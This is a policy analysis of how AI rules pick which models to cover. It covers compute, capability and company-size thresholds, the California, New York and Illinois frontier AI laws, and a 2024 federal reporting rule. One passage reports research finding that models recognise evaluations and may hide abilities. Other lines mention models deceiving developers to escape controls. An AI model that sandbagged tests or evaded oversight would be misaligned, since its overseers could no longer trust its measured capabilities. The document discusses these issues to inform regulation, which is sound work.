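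The 2023 reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok-3 and probably GPT-4.5, but it could have missed most of the other leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI reports that most of the best models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By Epoch's own estimate for GPT-4, that puts them below about 6 × 10^25 operations.

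Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every four months. If reasoning training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it reaches the same level after eight months, and a developer can't expand it further without adding substantially to total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted, a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can only estimate whether the prediction was right, because OpenAI stopped publishing training compute with GPT-4. If the largest training runs again produce the most capable models, the threshold will work better, at least until developers find another way to improve models with little additional compute.

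### Distillation and open models

Distillation also makes training compute a weaker proxy for capability, because it moves much of a large model's ability into a smaller one with a low compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten.

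This is best read as an upper limit. Some of their examples show only that the new model is seven or ten times smaller than its teacher, not that it is equally good. In their direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models at equal compute and finds that those distilled from reasoning models offer the best combination of accuracy and cost at both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. It tests no larger models, so it is unclear how far the result extends towards the sizes that worry governments.

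Distillation and general efficiency gains help explain why small, openly available models catch up so quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that any ability appearing in the best models is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer. A LessWrong forum discussion, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, puts the pre-training of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open reasoning model from 2025, at about 3 × 10^24 operations, or a third of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. The formula for compute gives nearly the same result for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens.

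A reporting system can still be useful, but only if the dangerous ability first appears in a model above the threshold. If officials learn from a report that a new model can find flaws in hospital software, for example, they may have some months to get those flaws fixed before an unregulated model can find them too.

### Compute spent after training

Users can also improve a model's results without any additional training compute by using more compute each time they run it (known as inference). They can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Tarn, the imaginary company, found that its model could write a working program for breaking into certain servers about one time in five. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one working program.

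Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Going beyond that doesn't help with most tasks, but in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The exact factors are highly uncertain because they come mostly from experiments that were not designed to measure this trade-off.

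Training compute is most likely to understate a model's capabilities in cyberattacks, because repeated attempts help most when a computer can check the answers. An attacker can often check automatically whether an exploit works, whereas testing a recipe for a biological weapon requires laboratory work.

Cost limits this somewhat. A company that serves millions of customers can't multiply its computing bill by a thousand for each request, so Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers will do it just to avoid a threshold. But a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may need only one success, and can pay a high price for it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold systems and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference.

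### Gaps in the legal definitions

These techniques also create legal problems, because a company may be able to use them to stay below a threshold without making its model much less capable. Pistillo and Villalobos examined Biden's order and the AI Act for such loopholes and proposed a remedy for each.

| Technique | Gap | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Biden's order did not specify whether this compute counts | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
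| Reusing a model, including distillation | Neither text dealt with the compute behind the older model | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | Savings of 20% to 76% can keep the result below the threshold | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth of its normal level |
| Heavy use of inference | Neither text counted it | Convert the excess into equivalent training compute and add it |

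The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Random variation in the loss is around 1%, so the figure is based on an improvement of at least 2%, which takes 14.4% more compute. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning do not count, so thousands of people who adapt existing models would have nothing to report. Reasoning training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, can now easily exceed 15%, so it would often count for the leading models.

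The remedy for distillation is harder to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that trains a very large model, never sells it, and uses it only to teach a smaller one below the threshold. The company could avoid reporting the larger model if the duty to report begins when a model goes on the market. Under Biden's order, the duty began with development, so the company would have had to report the larger model anyway. The gap is wider when the teacher model belongs to another company, which may not have disclosed its compute. Setting a threshold ten times lower for distilled models instead would make many more developers report, although distillation often reduces training compute by much less than a factor of ten.

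Counting inference compute would be even harder. The developer decides how much compute to use for training, but its customers partly decide how much to use on each task. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can run it for as long as they like, so the same model could go from below the threshold to above it because someone else used more compute to run it.

The European Commission has since settled some of these questions in its guidelines, and the United States would need to settle them too if it set a new federal threshold. Careful definitions can close gaps caused by ambiguous wording, but they can't do much about a developer that needs less compute because it has better methods.

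### Models missed and models caught needlessly

Raising the threshold reduces the number of needless reports but increases the number of dangerous models that go unreported. These two errors have very different consequences. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to file a report and run some tests, and an official has to read the results. This work becomes a burden as more models cross the threshold. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and many will be far behind the best models at that time. Hooker thinks the biological threshold of 10^23 already had this problem in 2024, since the models near or above it did not seem clearly riskier than their predecessors.

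A missed model can do much more harm, because officials may first learn of its abilities after someone has used them. Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. The American threshold would have to fall by a factor of more than 30 to include a model like DeepSeek-R1-0528, and the agency would then have to sort through many more unremarkable models.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed compute threshold with one that moves each year. Regulators would rank the year's models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests of specific risks, and examine the top 5% to 10%. Their workload would be steadier, and a strong model trained with little compute could still be selected. But most test scores exist only after training, so the government would lose much of its early warning. It would also need data on all the other models to identify the top group.

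It seems better to keep the compute threshold for early notice and add a second way to bring in models that it misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, similarly advises lawmakers to allow for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. The European Commission can designate individual models that fall below its threshold of 10^25 operations. Biden's order set out no such procedure. This power is useful only if officials learn what a model can do, and they receive no reports on models below the threshold.

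## Thresholds based on capability or company size

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, so it could cover a dangerous model regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and a company can't stay below it through efficient training or distillation. To set one, a regulator has to choose a harm, find a test that measures how much a model contributes to it, decide what score is too high, and decide who runs the test and when.

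### From a harm to a score

The capability clause in Biden's 2023 order covered models with "high levels of performance" at certain dangerous tasks, but the administration didn't say which test or score would show this. Two companies with similar models could have reached opposite conclusions in good faith about whether the clause covered them, so in practice reporting depended mostly on the compute threshold.

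A usable threshold for cyber attacks might address the harm from break-ins to widely used server software. Testers would give the model 40 servers, each with an unpublished flaw, and the model would be over the threshold if it broke into at least eight (20%). The developer would run the test before release, and a government laboratory would repeat it.

The figure of 20% is arbitrary, since nobody knows at what success rate a model starts to make real attackers much more dangerous. Chance also affects the result. A model with a true success rate of 25% is over the threshold, but in about 18% of tests with 40 servers it will break into seven or fewer and appear to be under it. Testing on 200 servers reduces that error to about 4%, but requires building five times as many servers. Tarn, the imaginary company, has a model that succeeds about one time in five, so luck would largely decide whether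 the threshold covers it.

A model that met the order's definition still met it if the developer added safeguards. To apply such a clause, testers have to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests, so the developer usually has to give them a version without safeguards.

### The levels developers set for themselves

The largest developers already set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI has two for cyber attacks, called High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. High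 models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, so OpenAI has to test for these capabilities before training ends.

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, its highest threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed there. OpenAI still began releasing Astra two days later, but because of the classification it restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

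Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, which it applied to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns teams with expert help and new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do by itself, which testers can try on a computer, while Anthropic's levels depend on uplift, or how much more people can do with the model's help than without it. A biology exam can't measure uplift, however hard the questions are. The most direct method is to give two similar groups the same laboratory task, let only one group use the model and compare the results. This is slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on substitutes such as written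 questions and experts' opinions.

Each of these levels is a description, not a number. Company staff look at many test results and decide whether the description fits, and the company profits if they decide it doesn't. Outsiders can question the decision only if they see the results and know how the tests were run.

### Problems with the tests

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. Tarn's model would score far higher with ten attempts at each server than with one, and better instructions or software tools can have a similar effect. Real attackers will have months to find the best method, while a test before release may last only a few weeks. A regulator should therefore specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of compute, and set the threshold score lower to allow for capabilities the testers miss.

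Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. When the researchers compared a random test with a random real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. The study shows only that models recognise tests, and its models are well over a year old. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in use, or hide an ability. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, or briefly train the model on the dangerous task, which makes it harder for the model to hold back.

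A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, becomes saturated when good models can solve nearly all of it. A saturated benchmark still shows that a model is above the threshold, but no longer shows whether it is slightly or far above. Scores may also rise because the problems have leaked into the training data. OpenAI went from its first launch treated as High in cyber to its first Critical model in about seven months, so a regulation that named a particular benchmark could be outdated within a year. An agency can prevent leaks by keeping its problems secret, as the federal government does with the classified benchmark for its voluntary review, but this makes it harder for companies to predict the result.

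De Mooy argues that the government can keep the technical details secret but should publish the categories of ability that lead to a review and the standard of evidence it applies, so that companies can predict when a model will be reviewed. She also points out that testing a single model can miss risks that arise when several models work together, share information and use outside tools. Each of a company's models could pass the test, and the company could then combine them into a system that nobody has tested.

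### Testing after a compute trigger

De Mooy wants a developer to know before a training run ends whether the government will review its model. A capability threshold alone can't provide this, because nobody can measure an ability the model doesn't yet have. The duty to test is also circular if it applies only to companies with dangerous models, because a company has to run the tests to learn whether they are required. A careless company can then avoid the duty by never testing.

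Heim and Koessler consider measured ability a better guide to risk than compute, but they reject capability tests as the initial trigger. They prefer to test models after a compute threshold has been crossed. They would also let a regulator require some safeguards based on compute alone, as a precaution, provided that the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Under this approach, Tarn knows before training starts that it will have to test, because its planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations is above the compute threshold. It runs the server test halfway through, at 10^26 operations, and again at the end. If the model breaks into eight of the 40 servers at the halfway point, Tarn has to improve its security before it has a more valuable model to protect. If the final model breaks into only two, Tarn reports the result and most of its duties end, but it has to test again if it later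 gives the model a long round of reinforcement learning.

This removes the circular duty, because Tarn can tell whether it must test from its own compute alone. But it doesn't catch a strong model below the compute threshold, and the test can still go wrong. De Mooy proposes combining the trigger with other information, including changes made after training, the number of users, and whether the developer plans to publish the weights. That would catch more models, but each addition makes it harder for a company to predict whether the rule applies, and De Mooy also wants the rule to be predictable.

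### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the developer as a whole instead of its individual models. The trigger would be a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, for which they give $1 billion as an example. They argue that much of the risk comes from how well a company guards its weights, how it uses unreleased models internally, and how it makes decisions about safety. These are hard to assign to any one model, especially when the company changes its models every few weeks.

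A company threshold also avoids several weaknesses of compute thresholds. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, but a rule that covered OpenAI would have applied to both. It would also apply to a small model that a large developer distils from a big one. Companies know well in advance whether the rule covers them, and a start-up with little money doesn't have to hire lawyers to find out that it is exempt.

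A threshold based on company size may miss a dangerous model built by a small company. As the cost of a given ability falls, more companies with modest budgets can reach it. California's legislature found in SB 53, the AI law it passed in 2025, that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. A company threshold also becomes less useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because people outside the company can then modify and run the model.

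Spending can be hard to measure too, since accountants can disagree about which salaries and chips count. A large firm may also spend a billion dollars on AI for advertising or logistics without training any frontier models. For early warning, officials would still need to require notice of particular training runs, because they can't tell from a company's size that it is about to start an unusually large one. A company threshold seems most useful for duties such as security, internal controls and whistleblower protection, which a company can't sensibly apply to one model at a time.

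### California, New York and Illinois

Three states use compute and company size together. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the rule by training its models in a small subsidiary.

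New York and Illinois lawmakers adopted nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in early July.

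| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | More than $500 million | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
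| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Maximum civil penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| First summary of incidents due | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

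Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. In all three states, the Attorney General enforces the main duties.

These laws close one gap in the federal rule that BIS proposed in 2024. They count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into separate runs. But the definitions don't mention distillation, so if a small model learned from a very large one, probably only the small model's own compute counts toward the threshold.

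Developers above the compute threshold have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise the results of those assessments when they release a model. Every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

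Combining the two tests makes these laws narrower than either test would alone. A powerful model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt, however much revenue its developer has. A company with little revenue has only the lighter duties, even if investors have given it billions of dollars. Tarn could be such a company. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, its training run would cost about $140 million, which it could pay from investment before selling anything. It would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but the main civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers.

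New York's lawmakers originally used a cost test instead of a revenue test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. Tarn's model would have met both conditions. But as chips get cheaper, larger and larger runs fall below a fixed cost threshold, while the revenue test is simple to check from a company's accounts.

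### Developers' own levels become law

All three laws require a large developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses these thresholds, but it must then follow its framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million if it doesn't. Company-defined levels such as OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 can therefore have legal consequences.

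This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody agrees on the right tests, because lawmakers can draw on developers' knowledge without writing a benchmark into a statute. But a company with strict thresholds takes on more legal risk than one with vague thresholds, and a company can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The highest of these fines, $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, is less than 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue, so public embarrassment may matter more than the money.

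Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. From 2028, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor assesses whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor isn't required to judge whether the company's capability thresholds are low enough, so a company could pass with thresholds that are too high.

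New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to mention a planned training run. New York can fine a company $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or contains false information, and its new office may write further reporting rules.

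The summaries of risk from internal use come closest to the early warning that the 2023 federal order was supposed to provide. A company may use a new model internally for months before release, and if it assesses the risk, officials should receive a summary. In California, however, a company can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the state, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

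### What companies have to report after something goes wrong

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. It can be:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
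- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Few events will qualify for reporting. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is not known to have hurt anyone, and no public account suggests damage close to $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report the attack to California only if it fell under the deception clause, and whether it did is debatable. Officials could learn the most from serious near misses before anyone dies, but these may go unreported.

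Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to recommend changes, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including attacks like this one. OpenAI itself has asked for stronger rules, proposing that developers be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

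The recommendations came out on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would have the state set baseline standards and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would move California towards having officials, rather than companies, choose the thresholds. The legislature would have to turn the main recommendations into law.

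California is also reviewing whom its law covers. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department must consider whether a company can determine its status before training, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria and capability tests do badly, so the department has good reason to keep a compute threshold even if it proposes a different number.

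As of early December 2026, none of the three states appears to have published a summary of incident reports, and none had been required to. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders can't tell how many California has received since January. The state's first summary, for the governor and legislature, must be anonymous and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because only a handful of companies are covered, officials may have to leave out most details to avoid revealing which one had the incident.

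## The reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024

The rule that BIS proposed on 11 September 2024 would have required developers nationwide to announce a training run before it started, which none of the three state laws does. It would have added one section, 702.7, to BIS's existing regulations on industry surveys. The Federal Register notice contains the proposed text and several pages of explanatory notes. The notes do not always match the text, and some of the differences would have affected what officials learned.

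### Who would have had to report

The reporting duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. Organisations included universities and research centres as well as businesses. The rule did not cover a Chinese developer with no American operations, and it apparently did not cover an American firm's subsidiary if the subsidiary was incorporated abroad. An American company that trained its largest models through a separate London company could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report.

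A covered person would have had to notify BIS if it was engaged in one of two "applicable activities" or planned to be within six months. The first was conducting "any AI model training run" above the compute threshold, and the second was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above the size threshold. BIS copied the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into the rule but did not make notification depend on it, so a company that trained a weather model above the compute threshold would have had to notify BIS too. Leaving the definition out of the test seems sensible, because otherwise each company would have had to decide whether its own unfinished model was dangerous.

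BIS did not define "plans". A plan can be a signed contract for chips or one of several options in a budget meeting, so companies could reasonably have disagreed about when the reporting duty began. BIS did define "knowledge", by reference to its export-control rules, but the proposed text does not use the word elsewhere.

### The quarterly calendar

Companies would have emailed notifications four times a year, each covering their plans for the next six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have had to include everything planned until 15 October. BIS would then have replied with detailed questions.

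| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification of applicable activities | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Revision of an incomplete notification or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS points out the problem |
| Answers to further questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |
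| Confirmation that there is nothing more to report | Each of the next seven quarterly dates |

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary company, decides in March to begin its three-month run on 1 June. It notifies BIS on 15 April. If BIS sends its questions on 1 May, Tarn has until 31 May, the day before training starts, to describe the run and its security. The run ends around 1 September, and Tarn tests the model for the rest of that month. Its July report came too early to include these tests, and the next notification is due on 15 October. If BIS again takes about two weeks to send questions, Tarn can wait until the end of November to hand over the results, even if it releases the model on 1 October.

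Under the rule, officials would therefore have learned early about training runs, but not necessarily about any dangers the models posed. BIS could presumably have asked for results sooner under its general survey powers, but the proposal did not require companies to report them before releasing a model, or to delay training or release while officials read their answers.

The reporting schedule also left a gap for short runs. In the notes, BIS wrote that reports would cover "activities that occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the following six months, but the proposed text required companies to identify only the planned ones. Under that wording, a company that decided on a run in late April and finished it in June might never have had to report it. Runs that short were possible, since a cluster at the size threshold could finish a reportable one in about 33 days.

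Two groups that supported the rule wanted BIS to deal with such surprises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested extra reports on significant unexpected developments and a schedule based on how long large runs usually take in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. It wanted a voluntary channel for company staff and outside evaluators as well, which could have alerted BIS to things a company left out.

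### Penalties

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the penalties already in its survey regulations rather than writing new ones for AI developers. It reproduces those regulations on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page. If a company does not answer a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena, and if the company defies it, the government can ask a federal court to order the company to answer. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

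The fine is negligible for a company that can spend $70 million on a training run, so any deterrent would have come from the possible prison sentence and the embarrassment of a court case. The rule also left unclear whether a company could be punished for never sending its first notification. The penalties in the survey regulations apply to people who receive a survey or other request for information and fail to answer it properly, and this company would not have received one. The Defense Production Act has its own criminal penalty, which probably covers this case, but BIS should have made that clear in the rule.

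Another provision carried over from ordinary surveys lets BIS exempt a company that has been in business for less than a year. This is reasonable for a survey of machine-tool makers, for example, because a new firm has little to report. But a new AI company with enough money could be planning one of the largest training runs in the world, though BIS would not have had to exempt it.

### What a developer would have disclosed

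The proposed text listed four topics that BIS's questions had to cover:

- ongoing or planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and cyber protection of the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owns and who possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them;
- the model's results in relevant red-team tests, together with what the company has done to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improve those results or strengthen the model's security;
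- other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

Tarn's first answer might describe where its chips are, who can enter the building and how the company checks for tampering with the training data. The second answer matters most after training, when a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. Ownership and possession are separate questions because a company can own a model whose weights are on a cloud provider's computers.

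The questions "must address, but may not be limited to" these topics, so most of the detail would have been in a questionnaire that BIS had not published for comment. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), from a trade group for technology companies, asked for an open consultation on the questionnaire.

BIS worded the red-team item loosely, referring in the proposed text only to "relevant AI red-team testing" without defining "relevant" or mentioning NIST. Until NIST wrote its guidance, Biden's order required existing test results on four subjects, from biological weapons to self-replication. BIS repeated those subjects in its notes and added tests of reliability. Chemical and nuclear weapons appear in the definition of a dual-use foundation model but not among the four subjects, so BIS would probably have had to ask about them under one of the broader topics.

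Like the order, the proposed rule did not require companies to run any tests, so if Tarn had never tried its model on server software, it could truthfully have reported no results. BIS could have used the fourth topic to ask why, and an unconvincing answer would have been informative. The proposal also did not give officials access to the model, so they would have had to judge the model from the company's account.

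### The survey of January 2024

BIS had already tried out much of this. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS called this a pilot survey in its press release on the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote that major AI developers and providers of computing power had sent initial responses before BIS proposed the rule.

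BIS did not say in the notice how many companies it had surveyed or what it had learned. Some of the survey's content can be inferred from complaints by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), another trade group. SIIA (2024) wrote that the benchmarks collected in the survey were imperfect measures that companies could game, and that BIS should refine its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. It also objected to a focus on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and thought the questions overstated the role of outside evaluators, who it said can rarely decide whether a model is fit for release.

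These complaints suggest that the survey went well beyond chips and security to ask how companies made safety decisions. SIIA had a fair point about pauses, because a company may respond to a danger by adding a safeguard instead of stopping work. But a government that wants early warning has good reason to ask what would make a developer stop, and a company could have explained its other safeguards in the same answer. SIIA asked for more room for such explanations.

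Under the proposed rule, companies that had already completed the survey would have reported only additions and changes to their answers.

### Hours, frequency and the public comments

BIS estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, the most it expected, that comes to about 333 hours each, or 83 a quarter. CCIA said the estimate vastly understated the work, and SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also thought it too low. The Chamber pointed out that a report would need input from people who run the computing clusters, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for computing and give legal advice.

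The three groups may well have been right, but none offered its own figure. Even if the true burden was ten times BIS's estimate, or about 3,300 hours a year, the work would take less than two full-time employees. At $200 an hour, it would cost about $670,000, or 1% of the cost of a single 10^26 run at 2024 prices. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supports the quarterly schedule, similarly describes compliance costs as minimal compared with the cost of building large models.

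The industry groups wanted fewer reports but did not ask BIS to drop the rule. The Chamber preferred one report a year, while CCIA and SIIA would have accepted one or two. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions instead of 30. All three asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster or model it had already reported, and CCIA proposed letting the company just confirm that nothing had changed. In its notes, BIS had promised a simple notification for companies with no changes, but the proposed text offered that option only to companies with no applicable activities.

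Annual reports would have undermined the purpose of the rule. A company that decided on a new training run shortly after its yearly report could have trained, tested and released the model before the next one was due. OpenAI released GPT-5 six months after GPT-4.5. A better way to reduce paperwork would have been to keep the quarterly dates, shorten the questionnaire and let companies report only changes.

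SIIA worried that BIS would collect so much information that the important parts would be hard to find, and CCIA doubted that BIS could review it all quickly. The Center for AI Policy agreed that BIS would need enough resources but drew the opposite conclusion about how often companies should report. Both trade groups urged BIS to adopt a common method for counting compute and recommended the one leading developers had agreed on through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, called the rule "a promising first step".

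### The legal basis in section 705

BIS based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He may require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. The section also mentions studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated the President's power under the section to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

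The information must therefore serve the Act's purposes, and BIS spent much of its notice arguing that it would. BIS began by pointing out that companies that make aircraft, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI. It argued that the government needed to know who was building more capable models so that it could make sure these manufacturers had access to them. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable, since an unpredictable one could cause a fatal accident in a weapon system, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, BIS argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use such models, and that test results would help officials decide whether defence companies needed new investment to counter them.

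One could object that Congress wrote section 705 to help the government find out what American factories could produce, not to create a permanent system for monitoring the safety of a new technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has regulations that give this view some support. They describe a typical survey as asking about facilities, suppliers, employment, sales and finances. When BIS created the regulations in 2015, it described surveys as a way to gather data for studies of the health and competitiveness of industry. On the page for another of its surveys, BIS tells companies that it will treat their forecasts as speculative and use them for aggregate statistics. Under the AI rule, by contrast, officials would have read each company's plans individually, and the reports would have continued for as long as the company kept training large models.

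Grabow (2026) makes a broader complaint about the Act as a whole. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever-expanding definition of national defence to turn the law into a general-purpose economic tool. He is writing about subsidies, but a reporting duty for chatbot developers could be another example.

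BIS had a good argument from the wording of section 705, which authorises regulations and reports in general terms. The sentence on industry studies says the power "includes" them, so they are an example of the power and not a limit on it. The language quoted in the notice doesn't restrict BIS to a single questionnaire. The Act's definition of national defence also covers homeland security. The Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS strengthen the connection to national defence by mentioning critical infrastructure, which the Act also covers.

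The argument is strongest for questions about security and reliability, because the armed forces buy products built on these models. It is weaker for questions about whether a consumer chatbot could help an amateur with a biological weapon, because BIS had to reason that officials might respond by investing in the defence industry. Section 705 is also only a power to gather information, so officials would have needed another law to forbid a release based on the reports. Even the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. A specific law would have made much of BIS's reasoning unnecessary. BIS never adopted the rule, so the courts never had to assess the final version of the argument.

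### Keeping the reports secret

A foreign intelligence service that obtained a complete set of reports would have learned where each leading American developer kept its most valuable models and how it guarded them. BIS recognised that the information was "extremely sensitive" and relied on the Act's confidentiality clause, section 705(d), to protect it. Under the implementing regulations, BIS treats everything companies submit in response to a survey as confidential. Officials may disclose it only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, decides that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule can face the same penalties as a company that wilfully refuses to answer.

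CCIA and the Chamber wanted BIS to explicitly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether it would. Most of a developer's report would probably have been exempt anyway, because the Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets, confidential commercial information, and records that certain other laws protect from disclosure. But stating the exemption in the rule would have had no downside for BIS and could have prevented litigation.

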